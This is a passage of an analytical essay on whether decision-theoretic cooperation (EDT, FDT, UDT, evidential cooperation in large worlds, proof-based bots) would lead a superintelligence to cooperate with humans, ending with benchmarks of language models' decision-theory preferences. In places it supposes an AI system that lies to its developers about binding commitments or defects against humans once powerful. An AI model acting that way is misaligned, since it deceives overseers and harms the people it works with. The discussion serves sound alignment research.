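Finnveden expects that, more generally, an EDT agent wants its successor to help those with whom the original agent was correlated when it made the change, and to ignore any new correlations the successor has. Suppose an early AI system reasons much like the people who built it. It estimates that they are 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate if it commits to cooperating than if it doesn't, so in the usual game it makes the commitment. Its successor would still cooperate with them, even if it were far more capable and had almost nothing in common with them,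 because the commitment rests on the earlier system's correlation with them. A correlation that came from human text could therefore continue to affect decisions after the similarity behind it had gone.

The successor could still revise its estimate of that correlation. Suppose two agents can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the gap is above 1/3. A test will show that the gap is either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability. Cooperating without the test is worth −$0.10 on average. Cooperating only if the gap turns out to be 0.5 is worth $0.25 on average, so the test is worth buying if it costs less than $0.25. An early system's overestimate of how much it had in common with humans would therefore not protect them for long if its successor could find out the truth.

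The successor would have to make these estimates without using the earlier system's actual decision as evidence. Once that decision is known, nobody else's choice can change its probability, so the gap from their side is zero.

Finnveden finds some of the results puzzling even when neither side can observe or predict the other's choice. One concerns whom an EDT agent should help. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, with a gap of 0.5 in each case and no correlation in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send one of the others $3. If Alice pays Carol, this is evidence that Bob will do the corresponding thing and pay Alice. Paying Carol is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 to Alice, although her choice is not evidence about Carol's.

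The same asymmetry could arise between humans and an AI system that understands them very well. The system might know so much about a person that its choice gave it no further evidence about hers, while her choice still gave her evidence about the system's. It would then have a reason to help her only if a chain of such evidential links led back to someone who could help the system.

The table shows what each kind of agent does in the usual game.

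| Other player | Son of CDT | Successor of an EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made after the change | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Copy made before the change | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Human who knows nothing of the change but has matched the system 95% of the time | Defects | Cooperates if the match extends to the decision to commit | Cooperates if her choice depends on the same reasoning |
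| Human who reads the system's code and responds as above | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

### Committing before learning more

An agent may do better by committing before it learns what others will do. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, shows this with a 20-player game based on one of Hofstadter's. A player who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and a player who defects gets $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

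One player decides to cooperate and takes her reply to the post office. A postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her choice now gives her hardly any evidence about theirs, so she switches to defecting. The worker has told the other players much the same thing, and most of them defect for the same reason. If they had all committed in advance to cooperating whatever the worker said, the prediction would not have come true.

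A superintelligence that can predict people in detail is like someone who has already talked to the postal worker. Oesterheld suggests in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs* that AI systems will probably think about superrationality before they know enough to estimate how many humans cooperate. While it still lacks that knowledge, a system should commit itself to cooperating, so that other agents make similar commitments. The suggestion is part of a proposal now known as *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which holds that in a large enough universe, we should benefit the values of distant agents we will never meet, because doing so is evidence that similar agents benefit ours.

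Oesterheld adds that AI systems may be much less correlated with humans than other evolved minds are. The order of events is also doubtful for language models. They learn about superrationality and human behaviour from the same text, so they may know a good deal about how people behave before they can commit to anything. But they don't know how distant humans would respond to ECL, so they may still have time to commit early.

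An *updateless* agent does what it would have committed itself to doing before it received some piece of information, even if it never made that commitment. For example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land tails.

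The same reasoning supports deals between parties who don't yet know which of them will be powerful, which Finnveden also discusses. Suppose an AI system and humanity each have a 50% chance of ending up in control, and the winner can give up 1 unit of resources to provide the other with something worth 3. Before either knows the outcome, the deal has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 for each of them. Afterwards, the winner only loses by honoring it. An updateless system would honor the deal even if it won.

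This reasoning is harder to apply to facts that the system could find out just by thinking. Two parties could make such a deal depend on a digit of π that neither has calculated, then ignore the digit when deciding whether to honor the deal. But a system can hardly ignore what it knows about human decisions while it works out whether humans would have kept their side. Finnveden points out that logical uncertainty causes many problems for the usual probability-based methods.

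Early commitments can also go badly wrong. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the proposer has committed to offering $1 and the responder to refusing anything below $9, neither gets anything. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden worries that people could make unwise commitments in a race to commit first. As one remedy, the post suggests keeping early AI systems away from questions about such commitments until both they and humans are better at handling them. But a system kept from thinking about these questions couldn't make the early commitment that Oesterheld recommends.

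### Whether a weaker system can bind a stronger one

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Similarly, a weak AI system might sincerely mean to keep a deal but be wrong about what it will do once it is much more capable.

Even if the system could bind itself, people would have trouble verifying that it had. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a company whose AI system wants to make a deal because a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy them all. Both sides would gain from a binding agreement. But the company can't tell whether the system has bound itself or is lying or mistaken, and it can't trust any tools the system offers for checking.

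They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it is broken. The car is worth buying only if it is more than 80% likely to work, but dishonest sellers who recognise a gullible buyer will offer broken ones.

This is a serious problem for a CDT system's cooperation with existing humans, because that cooperation depends on humans being able to see what the system has become. It matters less for an EDT system. If an EDT system commits itself because it resembles the people it learned from, that reason holds whether or not anyone can check.

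Both kinds of system still need the commitment to last. Whether it does depends partly on whether the early system makes a promise or changes what its successor wants. An adult may see no reason to keep a promise she made at four, but she may still love her parents, and she wouldn't choose to stop. By Soares and Yudkowsky's own reasoning about titanium cubes, a successor that had really acquired a goal or decision rule of this kind would want to keep it.

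An early commitment can bind a stronger system if the stronger system comes to endorse it. But the early system would have to bring about that endorsement in a mind it doesn't fully understand, and developers could undo its work with further training. They might also train the next model from scratch, in which case nothing the earlier system did to itself would carry over. Early commitment therefore seems the least reliable way for a human pattern to last.

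A value that the stronger system endorses doesn't depend on anyone's promise, but reflection or training could remove it while it is still half-formed. Inherited standards of judgement are harder to lose completely, because even a superintelligence would have to use some of them to decide whether to replace the others. These standards could give human ways of thinking a lasting influence on the system and still lead it to defect.

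## The argument that converging on correct reasoning creates correlation

A superintelligence might examine the habits, values and standards it learned from people and replace them with ones it worked out for itself, until nothing distinctively human remained. Its choices could still correlate with those of some humans, because reasoners who think carefully about the same problem may reach the same conclusion.

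### Hofstadter's argument

Hofstadter (1985) explains superrationality with a game in which 20 people each choose once, without talking to one another, whether to cooperate or defect, and each person's choice applies against all 19 others. Two cooperators get $3 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets $5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If *x* of the others cooperate, a player gets 3*x* dollars by cooperating and 5*x* + (19 − *x*) = 4*x* + 19 dollars by defecting. Defecting therefore always pays at least $19 more, yet each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and only $19 if everyone defects.

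Hofstadter argues that players who decide by reasoning alone, and know this about one another, should cooperate. In his view, an argument that is valid for one person is valid for everyone, so if reasoning leads to an answer, it leads every player to the same one. Either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects, so the answer must be to cooperate.

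He compares the players to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13. Neither can influence the other, but both will get 39. Suppose the girl has sealed envelopes containing other people's answers. She is about to write 49, notices her mistake and writes 39 instead. She now expects to find 39s in the envelopes, although nothing inside them has changed. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating because of a better argument should likewise change her mind about what the others have already sent in.

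Hofstadter compares the temptation to defect in the hope that everyone else will cooperate to a situation with a friend, Jane, who shares your taste in music exactly. Two concerts clash, and you would like Jane to go to the one you are missing and tell you about it. Her report would be more useful to you the more alike your tastes are, but that similarity also makes her more likely to choose the same concert as you.

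The argument holds only "if reasoning leads to an answer". Hofstadter thinks rational people have to accept that it does, since otherwise conclusions would be a matter of preference. Most of the friends he tried the game on defected, and whether careful reasoners converge is a further question. Even if they do, each player also has to know that the others will reach the answer, and that they know the same about everyone else.

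A game invented by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf illustrates this second requirement. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays more on average if there is more than a 10% chance that all 19 others will hold back. If they decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be at least 88.6% likely to do so. A player who thinks each of the others is 12% likely to push should therefore push too, and the others can make the same calculation, which gives everyone more reason for doubt. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that it would overtake very clever players faster than slow and friendly ones. Reasoning better doesn't guarantee cooperation if it also makes an agent better at finding reasons for doubt.

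### Agreement without a common source

Proponents of ECL give two reasons to expect distant agents to reason alike. Good reasoners should converge on the objectively correct way to reason, if there is one. Otherwise, they may still converge on what works, because successful agents tend to think in similarly effective ways. Both reasons could apply as much to a human and an AI system as to a human and an alien whose species has had no contact with ours.

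Two calculators will agree on a sum because both are right, even if one is made of gears, the other is made of transistors, and their engineers never heard of each other. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that the link might instead come from the history that any two calculators on Earth share. They answer that humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently, and that two species could arrive at the same decision theory in the same way.

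A simple model shows how much correlation this can produce. Suppose that either cooperating or defecting is the correct choice, and that a superintelligence initially considers both equally likely. It will find the correct answer with probability *m*, and a human will find it with probability *h*. Their mistakes are independent. They choose alike if both are right or both are wrong, so the correlation gap is

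[*mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)] − [*m*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *m*)*h*] = (2*m* − 1)(2*h* − 1).

If the superintelligence is always right, the gap is 2*h* − 1. In the usual game, where the gap has to exceed 1/2, the human must be right more than 75% of the time. The gap is 0.8 for a human who is right 90% of the time, 0.2 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who guesses.

If the system had also inherited human mistakes, the two would sometimes be wrong together, which would increase the gap. Reflection would remove that part of the correlation as the system corrected its mistakes, but it would also raise *m*, which would increase the part that comes from both being right. The convergence argument is appealing mainly because reflection, which is supposed to make the system less like humans, could make its decisions more correlated with those of humans who reason well.

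Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a weaker claim that doesn't require anyone to reason correctly. He imagines two civilisations that glimpse each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. Each picks one person to play a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating means accepting a 1% risk of death, and defecting means imposing a 2% risk on the other player. The players may have almost nothing in common, but each has been taken out of ordinary life to spend a day deciding how kind to be to an alien. Christiano thinks this shared situation makes their decisions slightly correlated.

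The gap would have to exceed 1/2 for this alone to justify cooperating. Christiano says the gap is probably not zero but could be extremely small. He adds that much of the correlation may disappear once a player has watched other people play such games, because she then learns little from her own choice that she hadn't already learned from theirs. So the common structure of deliberation gives some reason to expect a correlation, but hardly any to expect a large one.

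In 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, that converged with human players of the board game Go without learning from them. It was given the rules but no human games, and it improved from random play by playing millions of games against itself. It rediscovered corner openings that human professionals had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of variations that professionals hadn't known. The researchers also trained a network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to it.

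This supports the idea that agents converge on what works. It also shows that a system's agreement with humans can be temporary. A superintelligence might rediscover the human arguments for cooperating and then find a policy that does better without involving humans. Go is also unusually favourable to convergence because every game ends in a win or a loss, whereas decision theorists disagree about what should count as winning.

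### What the agent already knows

In the model above, the superintelligence hasn't yet worked out which choice is correct. Oesterheld makes a similar assumption when he restates Hofstadter's argument. A participant doesn't yet know which choice is rational, but she knows that if she decides by reasoning, she and the other rational players will all find it. For an evidential reasoner, the argument weakens as she becomes surer which choice is rational.

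Suppose two agents each act on the correct answer 90% of the time, and their mistakes are again independent. The table shows what one agent should expect the other to do, depending on how confident it already is that cooperating is correct.

| Confidence that cooperating is correct | Other cooperates if I cooperate | Other cooperates if I defect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 18% | 0.64 |
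| 90% | 89% | 50% | 0.39 |
| 99% | 90% | 83% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

An agent that is certain of the answer would take its own defection as a sign that it had made a mistake, and would learn nothing about the other agent from it. In the usual game, EDT recommends cooperating only while the agent's confidence is below about 83%. If an evidential reasoner accepts Hofstadter's argument that cooperating is correct, it loses the uncertainty that made cooperating worthwhile.

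An agent's certainty about its own act causes a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem unless the agent is already certain that she will take both. In that case, to work out what she would learn from taking one box, she would have to divide by the probability that she takes one box, which is zero. Oesterheld makes a related point about past behaviour: if two similar agents both chose the same option every time, a record of their choices would show no correlation, because neither agent's choice ever varied. The correlation that matters to EDT is in the beliefs of an agent who doesn't yet know what they will do.

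An agent's choice may also give it no further evidence about the other player's because it already knows too much about that player. Oesterheld imagines a perfect predictor who tells you that the 100th digit of π is 7 if you are going to raise your arm and 1 if you aren't. Raising your arm is then evidence that the digit is 7, but only until you look it up. Hofstadter's envelopes are sealed for the same reason, so that players can't see each other's choices. Likewise, a superintelligence that has already predicted a woman's choice gets no further evidence about it from its own, even if she reasoned flawlessly or the system would have made the same choice in her place.

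*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to common objections, raises this as a problem for ECL itself. Distant superintelligences may already know everything about us, so from their point of view our actions would be fixed and their choices could not influence what we do. The paper suggests that updatelessness might help, since an updateless agent acts on the commitment it would have made before it had this knowledge.

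Under FDT, however, an agent can be sure that it and its twin will both cooperate and still have a reason to do so, because the twin's choice depends on the same function as its own. Similarly, someone who knows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336 can still see that both calculators' answers depend on the same sum.

This doesn't help much with the woman whose choice the system has already predicted. She chooses without knowing what the system will do, while the system chooses knowing what she will do. Because these are different problems, the same decision function can return "cooperate" for hers and "defect" for the system's. Her choice would depend on the system's only if she had based it on an accurate prediction of how the system would respond, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem.

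FDT has no clear formal version, so it is also uncertain how similar two agents must be for the theory to recommend cooperation. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, FDT's supporters probably want it to recommend cooperation with near-copies, but the decision theorist Sylvester Kollin has argued that it might not. So a human who reasons well, but not exactly as a superintelligence does, can't be sure that a superintelligence using FDT would cooperate with them.

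### One rule, different choices

Two agents can follow the same rule and act differently. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, 20 people can win a prize by sending in their names, but only if exactly one of them does. If they all sent their names, or all held back, nobody would win. If all 20 reason superrationally, each rolls a 20-sided die and enters only if one particular face comes up. This gives a 38% chance that exactly one person enters.

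Chance separates the players in that puzzle, whereas a human and a superintelligence would differ because of what each can know about the other. Suppose both accept the rule "cooperate if and only if the other's choice depends on mine". This is roughly the policy Soares expects of a superintelligence, and a thoughtful person might well agree with it. We can first apply the rule to players who can read each other perfectly.

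*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes CliqueBot, the simplest program that cooperates in this setting. CliqueBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if that code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but changing the formatting of one makes both defect. FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, regardless of where the opponent came from or how its code looks.

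Each FairBot needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so the reasoning seems circular. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows how two FairBots can still cooperate. Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates, let *B* be the statement that FairBot 2 does, and write □*A* for "there is a proof of *A*". The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

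1. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 will find it and cooperate. So □*A* implies *B*, and for the same reason □*B* implies *A*.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "*A* and *B*" can extract a proof of each part. So □(*A* and *B*) implies *A* and *B*.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, holds that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.
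4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "*A* and *B*". Both FairBots find the proof, and both cooperate.

The two programs can use different systems of axioms, within limits. This result is the best formal support for the convergence argument, since agents with no common origin cooperate in a one-shot game because of what each can work out about the other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the result by computer for programs that search only for proofs of limited length. They also proved that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection.

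PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Because of the second condition, PrudentBot defects against a program that always cooperates, whereas FairBot cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues prove that a test of this sort is necessary. Among the logic-based programs they study, no program that checks only how its opponent treats it can both cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator.

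In a variant of this case, a woman replaces one of the programs and a superintelligence replaces the other. The superintelligence can read her mind as easily as a program reads source code.

| How the woman chooses | Her choice | System following FairBot's rule | System following PrudentBot's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates whatever the system would do | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Follows FairBot's rule and can prove what the system will do | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
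| Follows FairBot's rule but can't find a proof | Defects | Defects | Defects |

In the last row, the two players have converged completely. Both follow FairBot's rule without error, and both get nothing. The woman can't find a proof that the system will cooperate, so she defects. The system can't prove that she will cooperate, because she won't, so it defects too. Better reasoning by the system wouldn't change this, because the limit is the woman's ability to find a proof.

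In the top row, the woman's trust protects her only if the system follows FairBot's rule. A system that maximizes only its own payoff would do better with PrudentBot's rule, which is much closer to "cooperate if and only if the other's choice depends on mine". Her choice would be the same whether the system cooperated or defected, so under the quoted rule the system defects. If she also accepts that rule and applies it correctly, she sees that her choice won't change the system's, and she defects too. If she instead reasons that they share a rule and must therefore act alike, she cooperates and loses 1.

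Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against unconditional cooperators with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but you know it almost certainly won't. This is formally a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. They add that it would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, or if people cared about viruses as much as about their friends. A superintelligence that reasons correctly and has no concern for humans could see humans much as we see the virus.

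A defender of superrationality could object that two players who know they share a rule are in symmetrical positions, and should see that cooperating is better for both. That works for two FairBots, which can read each other, but not when only one side can read the other, because their positions then differ and the same rule can have different results. Barasz and colleagues say that people's ability to read one another bears "only the slightest analogy" to their set-up. Levine notes that people must rely on tone of voice and facial expressions, or on costlier devices such as contracts, treaties and audits. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky explain that they use proof only as a stand-in for reliable reasoning in general. So a human wouldn't need a formal proof, but she would need some way to tell a system that will cooperate from one that won't.

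### What convergence would have to deliver

A superintelligence may care nothing for a particular woman and have nothing to fear from her. Convergence then gives it a reason to cooperate with her only if her choice comes from the same reasoning as its own, applied to a problem that is alike in every way that matters, and that reasoning ends in cooperation. Accepting the same decision theory is not enough. If the system uses EDT, it must also choose, or commit itself, before it knows what she will do. If it uses FDT, her choice must depend on the function that it is computing. If neither of these holds, she can still benefit by reading the system well enough to make her cooperation conditional on the system's, but that relies on her ability to read it, not on convergence.

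Her reasons matter as well as her choice. Oesterheld points out that when someone does something only for a particular reason, their choice is no evidence about people who don't care about that reason. If the system cooperates because of an argument about correlated decisions, its choice is no evidence about a woman who cooperates because she is kind or because the chatbot seemed friendly, and it is no more correlated with the choice of someone who dismisses superrationality than with the rock.

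For this argument to apply to a human, the policy that superintelligences converge on must also include her. Oesterheld imagines someone called Dennis who decides that the rational policy for everyone is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". This fails because every other player could put her own name in the rule for the same reasons. But all superintelligences could agree on a rule that doesn't name anyone, such as "cooperate with those who can verify what you will do". That rule would still leave out most humans, because they couldn't verify what a superintelligence will do.

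The earlier model can include the chance that the two are not really solving the same problem. Let *s* be the system's probability that they are, and suppose that otherwise their choices are unrelated and each is equally likely to be either act. If the system always reasons correctly, the gap is *s*(2*h* − 1), and an evidential system cooperates when

*s*(2*h* − 1) > *c*/*b*,

where *c* is what cooperating costs it and *b* is what it gains if she cooperates. With a human who is right 90% of the time, *s* has to be above 62.5% in the usual game. If *b* is a thousand times *c*, a chance of about one in 800 is enough. That sounds encouraging, but these probabilities describe the system's ignorance. A system that could examine her closely would find out whether she was solving the same problem, and probably what answer she had reached, at which point the gap would be zero.

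Oesterheld doesn't expect the conditions for superrationality to hold very often on Earth, which is why he applies the idea to the universe as a whole. Suppose an agent's cooperation makes each of a billion distant agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate. The agent can then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate, although its correlation with any one of them is tiny. This could give a superintelligence a strong reason to help agents with other values. Humans would gain from this only if some of those distant agents valued human welfare, or if the superintelligence counted humans among its partners.

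## Whether careful reasoners converge on one decision theory

The convergence argument depends on careful reasoners reaching the same answer. They do in arithmetic, but philosophers have debated one puzzle in decision theory for more than fifty years and still disagree about it. The latest language models agree with each other much more, but on a theory that very few philosophers accept.

### How philosophers divide on Newcomb's problem

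In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take just an opaque box or take both the box and a visible $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Philosophers call taking just the box "one-boxing" and taking both "two-boxing". Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, calls this version fantastical but thinks realistic ones might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

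One-boxers point out that if the predictor is right 99% of the time, they average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. Two-boxers answer that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains.

According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and 31% gave some other answer. These figures cover 1,071 people. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

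Specialists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that of 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. If study leads people to the truth, this is evidence for causal decision theory (CDT). But people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to enter the field, and students may pick up the view from their teachers. In the 2009 survey, 18% of undergraduates chose one box and 16% chose two, while 21% of academic philosophers chose one and 31% chose two. These are different people, so the figures don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

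One-boxing is more popular outside philosophy. After *Scientific American* discussed Newcomb's problem, 652 readers sent in answers in 1974, and 74% said they would take one box. Robert Nozick, who introduced philosophers to the problem, found that his friends and students split almost evenly. Nearly all of them thought the answer was obvious and that the other half were being silly.

After long debate, decision theorists can usually agree on what a given theory recommends in a given case, but they still disagree about whether one-boxers' higher winnings count in favour of one-boxing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz sets out the standard view that being irrational sometimes leaves people better off. A blackmailer would leave a man alone if she knew he was irrational enough to refuse and suffer the consequences, but on this view, that doesn't make refusing rational.

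Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) think that refusing is the rational choice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a case called Bomb, which their critics use in reply. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one costs $100. The left one is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will kill her if she takes it. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected her to take the right box, and would not have done so if it had expected her to take the left. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

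Under FDT, she should take the left box. An agent who would take it even after seeing a bomb almost never sees one, so the policy saves $100 at a 10⁻²⁴ risk of death, which is worthwhile for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶. Under CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT), she should pay the $100, because she can see the bomb. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether she should judge the policy as it looked before she saw the bomb or the act now in front of her.

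### Wei Dai's doubts about updateless decision theory

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, recalls that it looked like a clear advance at first because it seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem and cooperation with a twin. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he argues that UDT has mainly uncovered new problems. He is no longer sure that the approach is on the right track.

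UDT assumes that an agent knows its own source code, so that the link between its decision and another agent's is a well-defined mathematical question, but humans don't know theirs. UDT also has trouble with values that refer to the agent itself, such as wanting money for *me*. A selfish agent about to be copied may want its two future copies to share a prize. After the copying, each copy wants the whole prize, so the agent's values have changed even though it has learned nothing that would make it regret the earlier plan.

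In another of Dai's puzzles, 90% of a population uses UDT and 10% uses CDT. They meet in random pairs to play the usual prisoner's dilemma once, and nobody can tell which kind of partner they have. UDT recommends cooperating, because the UDT agents average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 each if they all cooperate and nothing if they all defect. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

A CDT agent in this population would lose by becoming more like its neighbours. That weakens a common argument for UDT, which is that agents who start with another theory would switch to something like it once they could rewrite themselves. In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter replied that the CDT agents benefit from being a minority, not from their theory. If every agent used UDT but 1% sat in red rooms and the rest in blue ones, those in red rooms could also reason that they would gain by defecting against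 the majority. Dai answered that the situation isn't symmetrical. A few UDT agents among many CDT agents gain nothing, because the CDT agents defect against everyone.

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a different mathematical approach to the same problems, thinks later work supports the intuition behind UDT. But she argues that no theory can do best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver following any sensible theory will swerve if the other "driver" is a rock that can only go straight. When two drivers follow that theory, at most one can go straight while the other swerves, so at least one of them does worse than the rock did.

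How well a way of reasoning succeeds depends on who else is playing, which is a problem for the idea that reasoners converge on whatever succeeds. There could still be a correct theory, because a reasoner can choose well in a game and still earn less than something that cannot reason, such as a rock.

### What language models prefer

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a benchmark for how language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote. Of these, 407 test capability, for example by asking what EDT would recommend in a given situation. They have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. Random guessing scores 40%, and the developers think the best achievable score is close to 100%.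 The other 130 ask for the model's own attitude, such as whether it recommends one-boxing, and have no official right answer.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the capability questions were also more likely to one-box, as were models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge and in a contest where people vote for the better of two responses. The researchers compared questions about the same scenario to test whether stronger models lean more towards EDT or are just better at recognising which answer is EDT's. General capability still predicted a model's attitude after they accounted for how well it understood the scenario.

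The trend has continued. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models viewed EDT more favourably. The benchmark's developers later found a correlation between capability and rejecting CDT of 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 across all developers.

The attitude scores are a rough measure. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that her code will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, although someone could easily say no without agreeing with CDT. The questions also rarely separate EDT from FDT, so a high "EDT" score mostly means that a model rejects CDT.

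Models gave much more definite answers when asked more directly which decision theory is correct. In August 2026, the researchers who trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas put this question to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. Fable often added that it preferred this general family of theories. Before the prisoner's dilemma training, Kimi also mostly named FDT or UDT when it rejected CDT, and seldom EDT.

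Philosophers who specialise in decision theory mostly favour two-boxing, which fits CDT, while language models move away from it as they become more capable. The theory the models favour most, FDT, has hardly any academic support. According to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical blog post, only a handful of academic decision theorists accept it, so careful thought can't be leading both groups to the same answer.

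### Truth or a common source

The models could agree because FDT is right and they now reason well enough to see it, or because they learned from the same writing. FDT's supporters have written about it at great length on LessWrong, while much academic work on CDT is in journals and books. Commenters on the benchmark results suspected that Anthropic trains its models on LessWrong posts or text influenced by them, and that other companies train on Claude's output. If so, even agreement between rival companies' models would trace back to LessWrong.

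Agreement between models is weaker evidence for FDT if they are likely to be repeating a shared source. Suppose that FDT has a 50% chance of being correct, and that two models each judge such questions correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. If both choose FDT, its probability rises to 94%. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that both are repeating a source that favours FDT whether or not it is correct. Their agreement then raises the probability only to 61%. Asking each model 100 times adds little evidence, because the repeated answers show how stable its opinion is but are not independent judgements. A model that considered FDT only slightly more plausible than its rivals could still name it every time.

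A small change to Newcomb's problem gives some evidence of repetition. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven leading models in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4. All seven took one box. The tester then asked whether they would still do so if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With that change, one-boxing has a higher expected payoff only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. At 99% accuracy, one-boxers average about $991 and two-boxers about $1,010, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking two boxes.

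Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok calculated much the same averages as DeepSeek but still took one box. Claude said that switching would show it had never been a "principled one-boxer". With a perfect predictor, one-boxing would still yield one dollar more, and the tester apparently didn't specify the predictor's accuracy. But Grok's answer contradicted its own calculation, which looks more like sticking to a famous conclusion than applying the theory behind it. The tester asked each model only a few times and noticed that small changes in wording altered the models' stated confidence.

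Other answers shift with cues about who believes what. In another informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked normally, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think for itself. Mentioning LessWrong had a similar effect on Kimi. A model that had found a decisive argument should be harder to sway with such cues. But people also defer to experts on questions they have thought about, and a model told to think for itself may be reporting what it concluded on its own.

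Researchers could get better evidence by writing new problems with no published answers. If separately trained models agreed on these more often as they became more capable, and gave sound reasons, a shared stock answer would be a poor explanation for their agreement. Researchers could also randomly vary which group each theory is attributed to and see whether the models' choices depend on the argument or the attribution. As with game theory, the most informative test would be to filter the training text. If a capable model invented something like FDT without having read LessWrong, this would resemble AlphaGo Zero rediscovering human openings.

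Much of the current agreement among models in naming FDT probably comes from their shared training on LessWrong. That training explains the link between agreement and capability less well, since weaker models also learned from LessWrong, although stronger models may remember more of it. The unanimous answers also seem more confident than the arguments justify, since FDT's inventors say they lack a satisfactory account of the reasoning at its core.

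### The same theory with different estimates

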